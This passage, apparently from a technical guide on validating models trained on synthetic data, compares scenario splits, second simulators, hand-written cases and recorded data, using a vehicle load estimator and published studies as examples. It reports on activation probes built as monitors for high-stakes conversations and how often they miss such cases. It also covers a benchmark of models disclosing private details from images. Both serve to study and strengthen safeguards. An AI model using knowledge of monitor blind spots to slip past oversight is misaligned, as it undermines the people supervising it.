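Baygin and colleagues conclude that no validation method is best for every purpose. For the load estimator, the choice follows this rule:

| Prediction target | Test set |
|---|---|
| Missing seconds in known drives | Random windows |
| New drives on known roads | Whole drives, with other drives on the same roads in training |
| New roads, with calibration on each | Whole roads, using the first windows to calibrate and the rest to score |
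| New roads, without calibration | Whole roads, together with any related roads |
| A mixture of known and new roads | Both kinds of test, weighted by their shares in use |
| Conditions outside the training range | A separate out-of-distribution set |

In every row, the developer should also weight the test conditions by how often they are expected to occur in use. If a delivery company expects 70% of its driving to be on known roads, its expected squared error is 0.7 × 1.025 + 0.3 × 2.05, or about 1.33. When known and new conditions can't be clearly separated, as in the simulated city, distance-matched folds can replace the fixed shares.

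Reporting scores for both known and new scenarios is useful even when only one matches the target, because the gap between them helps the developer decide what to do next. If the comparison is fair, the errors of 1.025 and 2.05 suggest that calibrating on each new road could remove up to half of the error. If the error on known roads were also about 2, calibration would help little, and better sensors or a better model would be more promising.

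The main risk of reporting both scores is that readers will quote the better one for the wrong purpose. The score that matches the target should therefore come first, and each score should be labelled with what was new in the test, such as "new windows on known roads" or "new roads".

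## From held-out synthetic scenarios to real data

When a developer holds out five of the 25 simulated roads, the test has new bumps but uses the same simulated car. The simulator applies the same equations to every road, so its errors appear in both the training and test windows.

Suppose the simulated damper resists motion in exact proportion to speed. A real damper also has friction, and usually resists more when it extends than when it shortens. The load estimator may learn a relation between acceleration and load that depends on the idealised damper. That relation holds on every road the simulator can produce, so the estimator can do well on any set of held-out scenarios and still fail in a real car.

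Other shared regularities have the same effect. A simulated accelerometer may have purely random noise, while a real one drifts as it warms up. A language model generating examples may use certain words more often in one class than in another. The rule that assigns labels is also the same on both sides of the split, so a model that learns the rule's mistakes is scored as correct when it repeats them.

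Let R(f | s, g) be the average loss of model f on road s under generator g. A scenario split averages this loss over s but keeps g fixed. With only one generator, holding out more roads gives no information about how much the loss varies between generators, just as a single repository in SWE-bench gave none about the variation between repositories.

*Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts* (2026) tested models on later data from the simulator they were trained on. Their errors were stable and in roughly the same range as those of models trained and tested on historical records. The paper presents this as a check that the simulated data can be learned from, and "not a transfer result".

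### A second generator

Testing a model on a second generator shows whether it relies on peculiarities of the first, provided the model and the scoring stay the same. *UniLab* (2026), a system for training robots, moves an unchanged control policy between two physics simulators in both directions. It keeps the reward weights and normalisation from training, so a change in the score comes from the simulator.

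How much the test reveals depends on how different the two generators are. *Comparing Stochastic and Ray-tracing Datasets in Machine Learning for Wireless Applications* (Morais, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) trained networks to predict a radio channel 5 milliseconds ahead. Three of its generators (TDL-A, CDL-C and UMa) come from a mobile-phone standard and draw the signal's paths from statistical distributions. The fourth traces the paths through a model of a university campus. The table gives the error relative to the signal in decibels. The squared error is a tenth of the signal's power at -10 dB, equal to it at 0 dB, and ten times as large at +10 dB.

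| Test data | Trained on TDL-A | Trained on CDL-C | Trained on UMa | Trained on ray-traced campus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDL-A | -15.8 | -14.9 | -12.1 | +1.9 |
| CDL-C | -14.8 | -17.2 | -11.5 | +2.7 |
| UMa | -15.0 | -12.0 | -12.2 | +4.0 |
| Ray-traced campus | +11.0 | +12.2 | +7.8 | -8.6 |

The network trained on TDL-A lost only about 1 dB on the other two statistical generators, but on the ray-traced data its squared error was more than twelve times the signal's power. The statistical generators change only each path's phase during a sequence and keep its angle and delay fixed, whereas in the ray-traced campus data all three change as the phone moves. A network trained on the campus data reached -8.6 dB there, so the task is harder than on the statistical data but still solvable.

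In a second task, compressing a description of the channel, the score on the original generator was too pessimistic for one network and too optimistic for another. A network trained on UMa had an error of -6.2 dB on UMa and -13.1 dB on ray-traced data from New York. One trained on CDL-C had an error of -27.3 dB on CDL-C and -4.5 dB on the New York data. A developer who compared only the original scores would have chosen the network that did worse in New York. Morais and colleagues use ray tracing as a stand-in for real channels, but it is itself a simulation.

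Generators with different names can also share code and modelling choices. CAMELS, a collection of simulated universes for machine learning, has three main simulators that use different codes. *The CAMELS-CROCODILE Simulation Suite* (Nagamine, Oku and colleagues, 2026) notes that two of these codes descend from the same program. All three also treat the gas that stars and black holes blow out of galaxies in structurally similar ways, and their developers tuned them to similar observations. The paper therefore adds simulations in which the outflow depends on local conditions in the gas.

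They then applied a network trained on galaxies from one of the older simulators, unchanged, to the new ones. It failed to recover the density of matter and the strength of its clustering, and its uncertainty estimates were too narrow. The failures occurred mainly in simulations with more galaxies than any in the training set. Within the training range, the error in the matter density was only 1.5 times its value on the original simulator. Much of the failure therefore looks like extrapolation, so a developer should compare the ranges of the two datasets before attributing the failure to differences in the simulators' physics.

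With several generators, the developer can test every pairing of training and test generator. Thakkar and Shah (2026) did this with the three main CAMELS simulators in *Scaling and Cross-Simulation Generalization of Graph Neural Networks for Cosmic-Web Classification*. Their networks use galaxy positions to classify whether each galaxy lies in a void, sheet, filament or knot of dark matter. Because galaxies in the same run share one matter field, they held out whole runs, testing each pairing on 100 that were not used for training or model selection. Testing a network on new runs from its own simulator measures generalisation to new scenarios, while the other pairings also change the generator. On these runs, the best network had an average F1 score, which balances missed cases against false ones, of 0.652. A simpler network that uses the same ten measurements of each galaxy's surroundings,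 but classifies each galaxy separately, scored 0.481. These overall averages do not show the generator gap, which is the difference between same-simulator and cross-simulator scores.

### A more faithful simulator

Testing a model in a more faithful simulator can show whether it depends on the training simulator's simplifications. In the racing-car test of *SPiDR* (2025), a method for training controllers that must respect safety limits, the training simulator uses a bicycle model, which merges the left and right wheels. The test simulator adds tyre forces and motor dynamics. Across the paper's simulated tests, controllers trained with SPiDR stayed within the safety limits, while those trained in the ordinary simulator did not. Randomising the simulator's settings during training, a common remedy, was also not enough to keep controllers within the limits.

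*A Probabilistic Optical-Layer Surrogate for Risk-Aware Control-Plane Decision Making* (Karanam, 2026) reports optical-network experiments with test data from both a more detailed simulator and an independent one. The trained models predict the margin, in decibels, by which a signal's quality at the end of a fibre route exceeds the minimum it needs. For the first test, Karanam trained on data from the Gaussian noise model, a formula that treats distortion in the fibre as random noise, and tested on data from GNPy, a detailed open-source simulator. The results below are for a model trained on the layout of a US network.

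| Test data | Mean absolute error | AUROC, usable against unusable routes | Coverage of the 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, US network | 0.380 dB | 0.998 | 91% |
| GNPy, US network | 0.431 dB | 0.998 | 83% |
| GNPy, European network | 0.472 dB | 0.997 | 78% |

The error rose by only 13% on GNPy, and a new network layout added little more. This shows that the predictor did not depend on the shortcuts in the simpler version. However, GNPy is built on the same Gaussian noise model, so errors in that model would affect both.

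Karanam's second test used 2,000 examples from Mininet-Optical, an emulator that does not rely on GNPy's propagation model. Only three inputs were available from both programs, so Karanam trained a smaller model on GNPy data for this comparison. Its mean error rose from 2.74 to 11.31 dB, its AUROC fell from 0.889 to 0.667, and the share of its 80% intervals that contained the true margin fell from 84% to 25%.

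The margins vary more in Mininet-Optical than in the training data, with standard deviations of 14.31 dB and 5.47 dB. R^2 accounts for this difference by comparing the squared error with the variance of the margins. A companion network that predicts a single number had root-mean-square errors of 3.24 dB on GNPy and 14.52 dB on Mininet-Optical, or R^2 values of about 0.65 and -0.03. On Mininet-Optical, it was no better than always predicting the mean.

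Differences in physics between the two programs may not account for the whole drop. A quarter of the Mininet-Optical examples had margins outside the training range. Karanam also calculated the margins of the Mininet-Optical examples from a fixed threshold of 20 dB, while the threshold in the main GNPy dataset depends on how the signal is encoded. Scoring the examples within the training range separately, with the same threshold rule for both programs, would show how much of the drop remains.

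In this study, the independent emulator was a much harder test than the more detailed simulator. More detail makes a test stronger only if it changes an assumption the model relies on. For the load estimator, a simulator with four wheels but the same idealised damper would still have the original problem.

### Hand-written cases

People can write test cases that avoid the generator's usual patterns, as Ye and colleagues did for ReasonSTL. Such cases are most useful when the writer already suspects a particular shortcut.

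In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm. The language model GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 training samples. Its first attempts relied too heavily on particular words to signal high or low stakes, so the researchers had it invent varied situations first and then write messages for each. They also removed samples that a simple word-counting classifier could sort by words such as "minor" or "trivial".

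McKenzie and colleagues ran tests much like a scenario split within the generated data. They trained the probes on one language, length, tone or style, tested them on the others, and found no significant effect on accuracy.

About 100 difficult hand-written prompts still exposed shortcuts. One probe classified a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit as high-stakes, and changed its answer when the researchers removed the word "emergency". Jokes and a request that advocated "responsible money laundering" could mislead it in the other direction.

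Changing one word at a time gives direct evidence of what a model responds to. But the error rate on such prompts does not estimate the error rate in use, because the writers choose cases they expect to be difficult. Hand-written cases also cover only the weaknesses their writers think of, and are hard to produce for numerical data such as accelerations.

### Recorded data

Recorded data can remove all the regularities the generator introduces, provided the correct answers don't also come from the generator. McKenzie and colleagues tested their probes on six outside datasets, including chatbot conversations and medical notes. Five contain natural text and one is synthetic. The best type of probe had a mean AUROC of about 0.92, close to the 0.93 of a 70-billion-parameter language model prompted to do the same task.

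With the threshold set so that 1% of low-stakes conversations triggered an alarm, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes ones and the best language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that the probes are suitable as a first filter but not as the only monitor.

GPT-4o also labelled the test conversations, so they differ from the training data in writing style but follow the same labelling rule. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may partly have learned GPT-4o's own interpretation of "high-stakes". They checked some labels by hand and found high agreement, which reduces this concern. They also discarded ambiguous conversations, which probably made the test easier than real traffic.

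Adding just 32 labelled conversations from the intended setting (the outside datasets) to the training data improved the probes. With 256, probes trained on both these and generated data still outperformed probes trained on the outside samples alone. Checkervarty found that probes trained on generated conversations of the tested kind levelled off at an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.96 as more such conversations were added, while real conversations brought them to 0.99 or higher. Checkervarty also cites a 2026 study by Kirch and colleagues, who found that the effect of the generation method varies greatly between behaviours and is largest for those defined by a reply's intent.

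A synthetic test can also make a safeguard look worse than it is. In *VisualLeakBench*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave four models images containing private details, such as passwords and phone numbers, and asked them to read the text. They then repeated the test with a protective instruction. The synthetic set has 500 images of sticky notes, and the real set has 25 screenshots of items such as emails, forms and chat messages. The table shows how often each model disclosed the private detail in full.

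| Model | Synthetic, no instruction | Synthetic, with instruction | Real, no instruction | Real, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 74.4% | 2.2% | 44% | 0% |
| Gemini-3 Flash | 60.6% | 60.6% | 50% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 38.2% | 0% | 24% | 0% |
| Grok-4 | 20.4% | 0% | 16% | 0% |

For Gemini-3 Flash, the instruction had no measurable effect on the synthetic images but stopped every disclosure on the real ones. One request failed, so the result for real images covers 24 images, with 12 disclosures before the instruction and none after it. The drop is too large to be chance, but the 95% interval for the remaining disclosure rate extends to about 14%. When the researchers sent the private details as plain text, the instruction reduced the disclosure rate from 89.6% to zero in 48 trials.

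Wang and colleagues conclude that the failure is specific to the sticky-note template. All 500 images use that template, with different colours, positions and contents, so holding out some colours or types of private detail would not have revealed the problem. The rate was exactly the same in both runs, at 60.6% (303 of 500 images), which is surprising enough that a fault in the test software is worth ruling out. The models ranked in nearly the same order by disclosure rate on both sets, so the synthetic images were a better guide to the ranking than to whether the instruction works.

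Recorded data may cover only a narrow range of conditions. Karanam also tested a predictor on 11,209 snapshots from a working network run by Alibaba. Every route was usable, with a mean margin of 7.27 dB and a standard deviation of only 0.45 dB, so the data could not show whether the predictor recognises unusable routes. The mean error on these snapshots was 3.44 dB, compared with 0.43 dB on simulated data for the same operating conditions.

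Karanam attributes the larger error to the narrow range of the data. A narrow range can lower R^2, but it doesn't explain a large absolute error, because always predicting the network's average margin would have given a mean error of at most 0.45 dB. A mismatch between the simulator and the network or a fault in the inputs seems more likely. Karanam had to infer some of the inputs from other measurements, such as the length of each fibre section from the amplifier's gain.

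### Diagnosing a fault with four scores

Testing one trained model in four settings separates the gap between scenarios from the gap between the generator and reality. The settings are new samples from known scenarios, new scenarios from the same generator, scenarios from a second generator, and real data. The table gives made-up root-mean-square errors, in newtons, for five load estimators.

| Estimator | Known roads | New roads | Second simulator | Real car | Likely fault |
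|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 240 | 250 | 260 | It has memorised the training roads |
| 2 | 150 | 160 | 330 | 340 | It relies on a peculiarity of the first simulator |
| 3 | 150 | 160 | 170 | 340 | Both simulators lack something, or the real measurements are wrong |
| 4 | 150 | 160 | 330 | 170 | The second simulator is unrealistic |
| 5 | 320 | 325 | 330 | 340 | It is inaccurate everywhere |

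For estimator 2, 10 of the 190 newtons of total increase come from new roads, 170 from the second simulator and 10 from the real car. More roads from the first simulator would hardly help. The developer should look for an assumption that differs between the simulators, such as the damper, and vary it during training. Estimator 1 has the opposite problem and needs more training roads or validation on whole roads.

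Estimator 3 would look sound without the test on the real car. The developer should first check the sensors that measured the true load, then look for effects missing from both simulators, such as drift in the accelerometer. Estimator 4 shows why a poor result on a second simulator doesn't prove that the model is at fault. Estimator 5 has almost no gap, so it needs better inputs or a better model, not a different dataset.

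These interpretations assume that all the tests use the same trained model, the same scoring rule and a similar mix of speeds and roughness. Karanam trained different models for different comparisons, so the errors of 0.43, 11.31 and 3.44 dB do not come from such a set of tests.

An increase can also mean that the new setting is harder for any model. As with the class D roads earlier, the developer can check this by training a second model on the second simulator. For real data, the developer trains the second model on some recorded roads and tests it on others.

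The score from the real car is usually the least precise because it comes from few roads. With three roads whose errors have a standard deviation of 60 newtons, the 95% interval is about 150 newtons on either side of the average, nearly as wide as the jump for estimator 3. The developer can reduce this uncertainty by measuring the profiles of those three roads and running them through the simulator. Each road then has a simulated and a real error, and the difference no longer depends on which roads were chosen.
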